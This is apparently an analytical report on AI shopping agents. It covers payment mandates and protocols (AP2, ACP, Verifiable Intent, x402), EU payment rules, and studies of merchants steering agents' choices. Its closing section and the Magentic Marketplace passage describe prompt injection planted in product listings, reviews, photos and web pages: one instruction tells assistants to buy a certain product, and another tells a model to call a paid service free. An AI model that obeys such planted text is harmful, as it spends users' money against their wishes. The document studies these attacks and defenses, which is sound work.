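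EMVCo (2026), the body that manages chip card standards, proposed a remedy in a draft framework on 1 September. Its "Intent Services" would be a shared record where issuers, merchants and other participants could look up what a user has authorised and whether that permission is still active. The draft is not yet binding. A shared record would let more companies see how a person shops, so the final version will need strict rules on who can see which records.

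Even a single record keeper can count spending incorrectly. The payment provider Dakota warns its customers not to confuse a budget shared by all payees with a cap for each payee. With three shops and a €100 limit, a shared budget allows €100 in total, while a cap for each shop allows €300 in total. Fees also have to count toward the limit. If a $100 payment carries a $10 fee, Dakota deducts $110.

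Changing a spending limit can also accidentally reset the count of what the agent has already spent. Dakota used to require customers to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change its limit, which gave the agent a fresh budget. If an agent had spent 9,000 of a 10,000 limit and the user raised the limit to 20,000, the agent could spend another 20,000. Under the current system it can spend another 11,000, which is what most users would expect.

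### Roles and mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

AP2 is the most detailed public attempt to turn such limits into something that several companies can check. It divides a purchase among five roles, and one company can fill more than one of them:

- The shopping agent finds the product, fills the basket and places the order.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
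- The merchant sets the price and fulfils the order.
- The merchant's payment processor handles the charge.
- The trusted surface is the screen that shows the user what they are about to authorise and creates the signed mandate once they agree.

The trusted surface must run without a language model. Models may take part in the other roles, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code for every check. If a model controlled the approval screen, it could display €38 while requesting a signature for €380, by mistake or because someone had manipulated it. A wallet app, a browser or a separate part of the agent provider's app can act as the trusted surface, as long as the model can't use the signing key.

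Two mandates set out the user's authority. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account. It goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. If the user will be away, both start as open mandates that state limits. Both end as closed mandates for one specific order.

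This split protects the user's privacy, because the bank doesn't need to know which shoes they bought. It also hides the user's maximum price from the merchant, who might otherwise charge exactly that much. But a merchant that processes its own payments will still learn the maximum, because it receives the payment mandate too.

A hash ties the two mandates to the same basket. The merchant signs a file that lists the goods, the prices and the total. A standard formula called SHA-256 turns this file into a short string, and changing the file by even one cent produces a different string. The two closed mandates contain it under different names:

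checkout hash = transaction ID = SHA-256(signed basket).

A payment approval contains the hash of the basket it covers, so if someone tries to use the approval for a pair of shoes to buy a watch, the hashes won't match. An open mandate can't contain this hash because the basket doesn't exist yet. Instead, the open payment mandate contains the hash of the open checkout mandate, so the agent can't combine the budget for shoes with permission to buy something else.

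Many descriptions of AP2 are out of date. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes an "intent mandate" with the user's rules and a "cart mandate" that the agent generates later, and a code library documented on docs.rs still uses a structure named "CartMandate". In version 0.2, the open checkout mandate roughly replaces the intent mandate, and the closed checkout mandate replaces the cart mandate. Using the old names in software will cause errors, because a system that follows version 0.2 must match a mandate's type label exactly.

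The names may change again. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced AP2 version 0.2 and the protocol's transfer to the industry body that promotes passkeys. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a FIDO working group will draw on AP2 and a related Mastercard framework to develop its own specifications.

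### Orders with the user present and absent

When the user is present, an AP2 purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent chooses a means of payment and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves, for example with a fingerprint. The surface then signs both.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, the single-use stand-in for the card number.
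5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the basket and passes the token to its payment processor.
6. The processor checks the payment mandate and the hash, then takes the payment.
7. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

AP2's process is elaborate for an order that the user has seen and approved. According to AP2's documentation, an ordinary checkout can often replace it. The protocol is more useful when the user is absent.

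In that case, the agent first states its interpretation of what the user wants to buy. The user approves the open mandates on the trusted surface and leaves. These mandates contain the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates with its key and sends them with the open ones. Each recipient checks that the signatures link back to the user's approval and that the order meets the conditions relevant to its role.

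A recipient that doesn't understand a condition must refuse the order. Its reply can signal that the user needs to return and approve the final basket personally. A merchant can also require this approval if the request is too vague to fulfil with confidence.

The agent must not present an open mandate again until it has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Suppose the agent has a €120 limit and orders shoes for €115.50, but the connection drops before any receipt arrives. If it then orders a pair from another shop for €112, the user may end up with two pairs for €227.50, even though each order was within the limit.

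The weak point is that AP2 relies on the agent's side to follow this rule, although its designers regard the agent as a potential attacker. They advise developers to put the signing key behind ordinary code and to protect the receipts from the language model. Credential providers and card networks are allowed to refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to. They should refuse them, because an agent provider's careless code could otherwise let an agent spend the same budget twice.

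The rule also needs better wording. Taken literally, it would stop a monthly coffee order after the first successful delivery, because a successful purchase doesn't produce a rejection receipt. That can't be the intention, since a separate AP2 condition lets an agent reuse a payment mandate daily, weekly or monthly.

### A €120 mandate for one pair of shoes

Suppose the user who wanted running shoes is going away for the weekend. They authorise the agent to buy one pair for at most €120, including delivery, within the next 48 hours.

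AP2's *Checkout Mandate* offers two types of condition, allowed merchants and line items. The line-item condition lists acceptable products by their identification numbers, with a quantity. The open mandate therefore can't just say "road running shoes, size 43". The agent has to find suitable models before the user leaves and put each one on the list. If a better pair comes into stock on Saturday, the agent can't buy it without asking the user again.

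AP2 puts the price limit in the other document, the *Payment Mandate*, as an amount range with a maximum of 12,000 cents in this example. The Payment Mandate can also restrict the payee, payment method and payment date, and set a total budget for repeated orders. Both mandates have an expiry time, in this case 48 hours after the user signs.

The agent finds one listed pair for €109 plus €14.90 delivery, or €123.90 in total, and another for €115.50 with delivery included. The checks come out as follows:

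| Condition | Who checks it | €123.90 basket | €115.50 basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| An allowed payee | Credential provider | Passes | Passes |
| Payment mandate not expired | Credential provider | Passes | Passes |
| At most 12,000 cents | Credential provider | 12,390: fails | 11,550: passes |
| One listed pair and nothing else | Merchant | Not reached | Passes |
| Payment matches this basket | Merchant and payment processor | Not reached | Passes |

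For the €123.90 basket, the credential provider returns a signed error receipt instead of a payment token. The agent can then use the same open mandate for the €115.50 basket. A good agent would compare the total with the limit before requesting a token, but the user's money is safe even if it doesn't.

The amount check covers the whole charge, so a merchant can't get around it by moving part of the price into delivery. It doesn't cover money that somebody else collects later. If the shoes come from outside the EU and the carrier collects €18 in import charges at the door, the user pays €133.50 in total, even though every check passed.

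The credential provider sees the amount that the agent wrote in the payment mandate, but only a hash of the basket. An agent could therefore write €115 for the €123.90 basket. However, the token would then authorise only €115, and the merchant would probably notice the €8.90 shortfall.

Merchants have less reason to check orders for extra items. The line-item condition allows only the listed goods in the listed quantity, so adding a €4 pair of laces should make the order fail even if the total stays below €120. But the merchant performs this check, and a merchant that adds unwanted laces benefits from skipping it. The user would then have to notice the laces and use the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

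Developers also have to be careful with units. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of "100.50". If one company writes 12,000 to mean cents and another reads it as euros, a €120 limit becomes €12,000. The budget condition doesn't specify cents, and its example is "1000.00". FIDO should fix this before anyone relies on these limits.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

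The signatures show that somebody approved certain limits and that the order stayed within them, but not that the shoes are the right ones. The agent drew up the list of acceptable products, and if it included trail shoes by mistake, an order for them will still match the list when the merchant checks it. That check can catch a wrong size, such as a 34 instead of a 43, only if each size has its own product number.

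A signature also doesn't help with conditions that the mandate can't express. None of AP2's built-in conditions covers the delivery date or the right to return the goods. The payment-date condition only controls when the money moves, so the agent could buy a final-sale pair that arrives after the user needs it. Developers can define new conditions, but every company that has to check them must first support them. Until then, a mandate with a delivery date would mostly lead to refused orders.

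AP2's documentation argues that checking these conditions keeps the worst financial result "strictly bounded", even when the model chooses badly. That is true, but a spending limit protects users from large losses much better than from ordinary bad purchases. The bound here is the full €120, so an agent that pays €119 for shoes available elsewhere for €85 is within its authority.

The user may also have changed their mind since authorising a purchase. A draft on the site of the IETF, the internet standards body, describes a related gap in Mastercard's framework, which uses similar conditions. These conditions tie an order to what the user authorised, but not to the circumstances when the agent acts. If the user bought shoes in town on Saturday morning, the agent's mandate to buy shoes is still valid that afternoon. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task.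 Agent providers should also make open mandates easy to find and cancel.

The signature may not come from the user's own key. In one version of AP2, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface uses it to sign. In another, the agent provider signs with its own key after asking the user. Merchants then have to trust that the provider did ask. This version is simpler to set up, so it may well become more common, but it provides weaker evidence when the user and the provider disagree about what happened.

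Nishant Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes the aim as turning intent into an "explicit, cryptographically verifiable artifact", which slightly overstates what cryptography can verify. Before the user signs anything, a language model translates their intent into product numbers and limits. Cryptography can prove that nobody changed the translation afterwards, but the only check on its accuracy is the user reading the approval screen.

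### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a simpler mechanism, a payment token. According to the protocol's *Delegate payment* page, each token has a maximum amount, a currency, an expiry time, one merchant and one checkout session, and currently supports only single payments.

A stolen token is therefore of little use, and a merchant can't keep charging it every month. For the €115.50 shoes, the agent provider could request a token for exactly 11,550 cents at that shop. But the token can't give the agent open authority to buy things over a weekend, because it requires an existing checkout session. The agent provider has to store and enforce the €120 limit in its own system.

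The token request also has no field for a user-signed mandate, so the merchant learns that an approved business partner asked for the payment, but not what the user agreed to. This is probably good enough when the user confirms each order on the agent provider's screen. For autonomous purchases, the user and the merchant both depend on the provider's records.

### Mastercard and Visa

Mastercard worked with Google on a framework called Verifiable Intent. PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys* (2026) dates the framework's announcement to 5 March 2026, less than two months after Mastercard launched its Agent Pay infrastructure. At the announcement, Mastercard said it would build the framework into Agent Pay in the following months.

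Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), which was still a draft in April, describes a chain of up to three signed layers:

- The card provider links the user's identity and card to a key on the user's device. This layer lasts about a year.
- The user signs either a final order, which is valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits for the agent, which is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days.
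- If the user is absent, the agent signs the final order. Its signature is valid for about five minutes and comes in two parts, one for the card network and one for the merchant.

The last layer expires quickly, so a thief has very little time to misuse it. The framework also openly distinguishes limits that software can enforce, such as the amount, the payee and the merchant, from descriptions such as brand, colour and size, which only provide context. A user who asks for blue shoes in size 43 therefore gets firm protection for the price but not necessarily for the colour or the size.

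Visa's scheme focuses more on the agent's identity. With Visa Intelligent Commerce, announced in April 2025, an agent pays with a token instead of the card number, and the user can attach spending limits and conditions. In October 2025, Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol. Participating agents sign their requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature to tell a recognised agent from an unknown bot. That would help with the unidentified agents in Arkose's data, but merchants also need the payment conditions because a verified identity doesn't show what the user allowed.

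### x402 for stablecoin payments

The crypto company Coinbase launched x402 in 2025 for payments in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. It is named after "402 Payment Required", an old and rarely used web status code. When an agent requests a paid web page or piece of data, the server replies with this code, a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of that amount to that address. The agent then repeats the request with the signed transfer attached, and the server delivers the page or data once the payment has been verified.

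In the basic version of x402, the signature fixes the exact amount and recipient. This works well for an agent that buys a weather report for two cents. It works less well for buying shoes, because x402 doesn't define a basket, a delivery or a return, and a stablecoin transfer has no chargeback. The user's spending limit isn't part of x402 either, so it has to come from the wallet or a separate mandate. AP2's developers have published a sample in which an agent uses AP2 mandates with x402 payments while the user is away.

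### No common standard yet

A merchant that wants to accept most agents will probably have to support several of these schemes. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises merchants not to wait for one. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) describes the three companies' effort to make their systems work together.

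In the meantime, users may not get the protection they expect. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) uses AP2 mandates only when both the merchant and the agent's platform declare support for them. Otherwise, the order either goes ahead without mandates or doesn't go ahead at all. Agent providers should tell users which will happen, because a user who has signed a detailed mandate will assume somebody checks it.

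### The EU rule on amount and payee

Even a perfect mandate may not satisfy EU payment law. The 2015 Payment Services Directive normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The payer has to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint).

For online payments, the authentication must also link to a specific amount and payee. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the payer has to see both, and changing either one invalidates the authentication. If the user approves €115.50 to one shop in their banking app, nobody can use that approval to pay €123.90 or to pay a different shop. UK rules contain a very similar requirement. US federal law has no general equivalent, so American issuers largely decide for themselves when to ask for proof.

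A confirmed purchase fits this rule easily because the user sees the final amount and the shop before authenticating. An autonomous purchase is harder to reconcile with it. With an open AP2 mandate, the user authenticates when there is only a maximum amount and perhaps a list of shops. The exact amount and payee appear later in the closed mandate, which the agent signs, so the user never authenticates the final amount. Mastercard also leaves the question open, as its draft expressly makes no claim to comply with the EU rules.

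Agent providers have several ways around this, though none of them works for every purchase:

- For card payments whose final amount isn't known yet, the user can authenticate a maximum that the bank then blocks on the account. The €115.50 order would fit under a block of €120. But this is designed for cases such as hotel deposits, where the payee is already known, and a user waiting a month for a discount would have €120 blocked for a month.
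- The user can authenticate once when agreeing to future charges by a particular merchant, which then starts each payment itself. This suits a monthly coffee order, but not a search across ten shops.
- A bank can let the user put a shop on a list of trusted payees and skip authentication for later payments there. This is a good match for a mandate with two or three allowed merchants, if the user's bank offers it.
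- Payments of up to €30 can be exempt, but only until the user has made five of them in a row or spent €100 in total since the last authentication.
- Payments of up to €500 can be exempt if the payment provider considers them low-risk and keeps its fraud rate low enough. For a card payment between €100 and €250, such as the shoes, that rate can be at most 0.06%.

Whether an agent can use an exemption also depends on the payment technology. The payment company Worldpay supports the Agentic Commerce Protocol's tokens only for guest card payments. For these payments, it offers neither these exemptions nor 3DS, the standard method for authenticating a cardholder during an online purchase. A European issuer therefore receives no proof of the cardholder's identity and no request for an exemption, so it may well decline the payment.

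The EU is replacing the directive. Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, so agent providers should expect some of these details to change. It would make sense to let a user authenticate a maximum amount and a short list of payees in one step, for a few days at most and without blocking the money. The user would still know the most they could lose and everyone who might be paid, which preserves most of the current rule's protection.

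Until the law allows that, the most dependable approach in the EU is for the agent to search and fill the basket alone, then send the exact amount and the shop's name to the user's phone for approval. The delay matters little when the purchase is a pair of shoes that will still be in stock an hour later. But Google's example of an autonomous purchase is an agent buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale, and those may sell out before the user responds.

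## How sellers sway an agent's choice

A €120 limit stops an agent from paying €130 for shoes, but it doesn't affect which pair the agent picks within the limit. Merchants can influence that choice by paying for a better position on the page, collecting endorsements, warning that stock is running out or rewording a description. This is steering, which means influencing an agent's choice through visible features of an offer. Unlike prompt injection, it doesn't rely on planted instructions.

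### Position, labels and ratings

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked at a screenshot and had to choose a good product for a typical person.

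Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each changed the agents' choices. The table shows the effect on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures in the top row are derived from the study's estimates.

| Change to the offer | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
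| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

Low-stock labels had little effect or made agents slightly less likely to choose a product. The "Sponsored" label also made them less likely to choose it, but sponsored products usually also get a better position. With Claude Sonnet 4, a sponsored product in the top row still has nearly three times the odds of being chosen as an unlabelled one in the bottom row. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its odds are only about 8% higher.

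The agents also favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash those in the right half of the page. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Position still affected choices when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so switching from web pages to protocols won't remove the effect.

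### What a bad position costs the buyer

Suppose two pairs of running shoes suit the user equally well. One costs €119 and appears in the top row, while the other costs €85 and appears directly below it. The study's statistical model gives each offer a score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and the price subtracts 1.623 times its natural logarithm. The dearer pair therefore leads by

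1.224 − 1.623 × ln(119 / 85) = 0.678.

The chance that the agent buys it is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.678)) = 66%.

The user overpays by €34 in those cases, or €22.55 on average across all cases. If the two pairs swap places, the chance of buying the more expensive pair falls to 15% and the average overpayment to €4.95. The order on the page alone therefore costs the user €17.60 on average. The same calculation gives €5.09 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose choices depend less on row and more on price.

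This example applies only to products that differ in several ways, as most shoes do. When the researchers offered products that were identical except for a slightly lower price on one, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest one only about 9% of the time.

### Fake awards and fast offers in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gave agents to both buyers and sellers, whereas only the buyer had one in the mock shop. In this simulated market from Microsoft, customers' agents looked for the lowest-priced restaurant or contractor that met a request, such as a particular dish and live music. They searched a directory, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price, counting the value as zero if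 the purchase lacked anything the customer required.

When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But with ordinary search results, lengthening the list from three to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. This weakens the case that agents will help consumers by comparing every option.

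The researchers then had some businesses manipulate their descriptions. Some claimed fake Michelin listings, invented happy customers or warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though a strong injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injections often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business, and fake awards and claims of popularity also swayed the two small models.

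All the models favored the offer that arrived first. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and the third offer almost never, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests, even though it had ignored the fake awards. A merchant can therefore win a sale from such an agent without deceiving it, by replying faster than a competitor with a better offer.

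### The value of a single sentence

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a sales claim is worth in money, which can't be seen from how often an agent picks a product. They used pairs of closely matched headphones. In each pair, they added one sentence to one product's description, then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time.

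With GPT-4o, the phrase "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% of the price, or almost €20 on a €100 pair. "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9%, but "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth only 1.3%. Relevance also mattered, since a recommendation from audio experts added only 1.9% to the value of a coffee machine.

Some of this influence may be reasonable, because popularity and expert approval can be signs of quality. The effects of wording are harder to defend. GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for headphones described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although both phrases describe the same return rate.

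Other models reacted differently. Expert approval was worth only 1.6% to Claude Sonnet. First position was worth at most 3.2% to the models that were highly sensitive to price. This was far less than in the mock shop, probably because closely matched products are easier to compare. The study appeared in October 2026, but it mostly tested older models, so its percentages are a poor guide to the newest agents.

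Merchants can also use AI to reword product descriptions so that agents are more likely to choose their products. Allouah and colleagues asked a model to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one increased the share by 23.6 points.

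*Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect when agents choose between software tools. Adding heavy praise to a tool's description raised its share of selections by 43 percentage points with one small model and 44 with another. Agents gave no extra weight to claims they could have checked, so an honest merchant gained nothing by making specific claims.

### Newer models in a biased marketplace

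*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It tested agents from five model families in nine simulated marketplaces, where each task had exactly one product that was best for the user. When the marketplace presented its products neutrally, agents bought the best one 78.6% of the time. After the study introduced eight kinds of steering, including paid placement, biased ranking, hidden costs and popularity claims, they bought it only 17.3% of the time, even though the products and their full prices stayed the same. Buying a close second-best product counted as a failure, so the result doesn't mean that most purchases were bad.

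The strongest agent in this comparison, GPT-5.6-Sol on low reasoning, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. The researchers also tested each kind of steering separately in their general shop, where this agent always bought the best product if nothing steered it. Paid placement reduced its success to 63.3%, biased ranking to 75% and late disclosure of the full price to 83.3%. None of the other five kinds, which included scarcity claims and trust badges, reduced it by more than 10 percentage points.

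Newer models have become fairly good at ignoring sales talk, but they still rely too much on the marketplace to decide what to look at first. In one test, researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. The agent then viewed it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0.

With all eight kinds of steering switched on, raising GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning from low to high increased how often it bought the best product in the general shop from 51.7% to 90%. In a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, high reasoning was not enough. The agent found the best product in 90% of the neutral runs but in none of the 50 steered runs, where it always bought something from the first page without opening the second.

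### Tricks designed for people

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that manipulative web designs sway agents more often than people. It tested agents on 700 tasks with designs such as preselected extras and fake urgency. On the 600 tasks generated for the study, the designs worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. Urgency tricks worked on 22.7% of people and in at least half of each agent's runs. These results contradict Busch's expectation that agents will resist some of the pressure that works on people, such as countdown timers and low-stock warnings, a benefit Busch calls plausible but unproven.

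Buecheler and colleagues' results may explain why scarcity labels seem to sway agents in some studies but not in others. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product labeled "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but it no longer favored that product once it cost 1.6% more. Scarcity can therefore decide between equally good options, even if it can't offset much of a price difference. A vague request for "the best air fryer", one of the tasks in *DECEPTICON*, leaves an agent with many such options.

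Cuvin and colleagues also report that larger models and longer reasoning made agents more vulnerable, which seems to contradict *CAVEAT*. The tricks worked 38.5% of the time on the smallest version of Qwen-2.5-VL and 73.7% of the time on the largest. But the smallest version completed only 11.7% of the tasks, so in about half of its runs it neither reached the goal nor fell for the trick. Some of its apparent resistance was therefore an inability to do the task. *CAVEAT* gives agents no credit for such failures and includes newer models, so it's a better guide to agents in late 2026.

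Hidden and preselected costs remain a problem. In *SusBench* (2025), which covers 313 tasks on 55 real websites, both people and agents often fell for preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners well. But it consistently placed the order when the checkout total was 20% too high for the items in the basket, even when its instructions told it to check the sum and stop if the total was wrong.

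### Negotiating against a better agent

A merchant can also use its own agent to negotiate the price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much the quality of the agent matters. For a week, agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees without asking them to approve any deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs whose deals were not carried out, Anthropic randomly gave some employees the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and others the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

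For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 was neutral, deals by Opus scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if people believe the expensive one is worth its price, but *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also concludes that consumers with weaker agents can lose significant amounts of money to stronger agents.

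Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time, compared with at most 0.6% for the others. Better models rarely make this error, but one side can still get a much larger share of the gains. General ability doesn't fully predict which side will get more, since Alibaba's top model was capable but was the weakest seller against other companies' models.

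Consumers will probably be at a disadvantage in negotiations, because a merchant can spread the cost of an excellent negotiator over thousands of sales, while many users will rely on whatever model comes with a free plan. A user's agent should therefore look up fixed prices elsewhere before it negotiates and reject any offer that is worse.

### What works against steering

Telling an agent to ignore position barely helped in the mock shop. Shuffling the offers before the agent sees them works better, because merchants can no longer pay for a good place in the list. In the shoe example, a random order cuts the average overpayment from €22.55 to €13.75, but the user would lose only €4.95 if the cheaper pair were on top. Shuffling also can't help with offers on pages the agent never opens. A careful agent would compare the shortlisted offers in several orders and investigate further if its choice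 changes.

The best evidence is for comparing offers on stated criteria. Li and colleagues built a procedure that makes the agent establish the user's goal before browsing and verify its decision before buying. On a subset of the standard tasks, the procedure raised the success rate of GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller model than GPT-5.6-Sol, from 11.7% to 66.7%. In the 88-page shop, it raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate from 0% to 80%. But the procedure requires a capable model. The open model Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with it, and 22.9% after extra training.

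The criteria also have to be the user's own. When a request named two preferences without ranking them, such as low weight and long battery life, GPT-5.6-Sol treated the first as more important in 86 of 100 runs. The agent provider can prevent this by asking the user which matters more or showing the best offer for each preference.

The agent provider can set a deadline for offers from other agents and have the purchasing agent compare all those that arrive in time. This should remove most of the advantage of replying first, but it adds a short wait.

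Checking sellers' claims against a second source makes sense, but there is little direct evidence that it works. An agent can look up a restaurant's supposed Michelin listing in the Michelin guide. A claim like "our best-selling model" usually has no independent source, so the agent should give it no weight. Cuvin and colleagues tested a related method, in which a second model inspects each page and points out tricks. This reduced the tricks' success by 28.6% on average, compared with 12% when the agent only received definitions and examples of tricks. Ordinary code should check whether the basket adds up, since GPT-5.1 couldn't do this reliably even with explicit instructions.

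None of these experiments tested whether telling users about the runner-up helps. It probably would, because the employees in Project Deal had no easy way to see what a weak agent had cost them. A message such as "€119; the closest alternative costs €85" would make most people ask why. But an agent that looks only at the first page will also find its runner-up there, so it should also report how many offers it compared. For autonomous purchases, the order confirmation can include this information, while the user can still return the shoes.

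### Whether the law protects agents from deception

Many of the false claims in these experiments are already illegal if they appear on a page that people can open, even if only software reads them. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans some tactics outright, including fake reviews, unauthorised quality marks and false claims that an offer is about to end.

Outside that list, the directive's test is generally whether a practice would distort the decisions of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. UK law uses a similar test, and the US Federal Trade Commission asks whether a practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. All three tests are based on a human consumer, so they are hard to apply to a product feed that only agents read, or to wording that would sway GPT-4o but not a person. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services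 Act also prohibits manipulative design, but only on online platforms and only for practices that the 2005 directive doesn't cover.

Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal would extend the ban to every trader with an online interface. It would prohibit designs "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A new blacklist would name designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a new law.

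On a narrow reading, this still protects only people, because it refers to "consumers" and an agent isn't one. If a merchant misleads an agent while the user is asleep, no consumer has seen the interface. Busch's paper, published before the proposal, supports this reading of the existing rules. It lists the lack of any provision protecting agents from manipulation among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law.

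A broader reading starts from the effect on the user. Someone whose agent buys the wrong shoes because of a fake award has spent their own money on a purchase they would otherwise have avoided. The words "otherwise materially distort" don't require the consumer to look at the screen. Busch also argues that much of EU consumer law is technology-neutral, so the Commission could start by issuing guidance on how it applies to agents.

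The broader reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a merchant shouldn't escape liability because the customer delegated the shopping. But it could be unfair to honest merchants, because an agent can choose badly without being deceived. In Magentic Marketplace, Qwen3-4B chose the third of three identical restaurants 57.1% of the time, though nobody had deceived it. Courts would therefore need a standard, such as whether the interface would mislead a reasonably capable agent. Parliament and the Council could avoid years of litigation by stating in Article 10 that deceiving software acting for a consumer counts as deceiving the consumer.

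Even then, Article 10 would probably not stop a merchant from paying for a clearly labelled top position, replying first or choosing truthful wording that makes agents more likely to pick its product. Users will therefore depend mainly on their agent provider for protection against paid placement, which did more damage in the tests of GPT-5.6-Sol than any other single kind of steering.

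## Hidden instructions on seller pages

Paid placement works because agents look at the wrong offers first. A merchant can also give the agent instructions through prompt injection. If a merchant writes in the listing for a pair of trail shoes that AI assistants should choose that pair whatever the user asked for, some agents will choose it.

### How a product page can pass for an instruction

A checkout program reads the price and the description from separate fields, so nothing in the description can change the price. A language model has no such fields. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a model's input as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The user's request, the agent provider's rules and the seller's page are all in that sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to obey only the user and the provider. But the labels are also tokens,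 and the training makes mistakes rarer without ruling them out.

A person looking at a web page may not see instructions that an AI agent reads. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) planted six instructions for AI assistants in a fake council page about bin collections. The software that extracted the page's text dropped two and passed the other four to the model, including three that a human visitor couldn't see. The model read both the price a visitor would see, £52 a year, and an instruction to say the service was free. An agent that works from screenshots would miss text that is invisible on screen, but it can read instructions inside a product photo.

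### Where the text can sit and what it can do

An agent can't avoid the risk by refusing to read, because it needs most of these sources to do its job:

| Where the text sits | Who can put it there | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Product listing | The merchant | To compare products |
| Customer review | Any reviewer, including a competitor | To judge quality |
| Product photo | The merchant, or a customer who adds pictures to a review | To check colour or fit |
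| Order or delivery email | Anyone who knows the user's address | To track a parcel or start a return |
| Message from a seller's agent | Whoever runs that agent | To get an offer |
| Coupon site | The site's owner | To find a discount |

An honest shop can host an attack without knowing it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how a planted review could promote one product or discredit its competitors. In that case, the shop loses a sale and the user gets a worse product.

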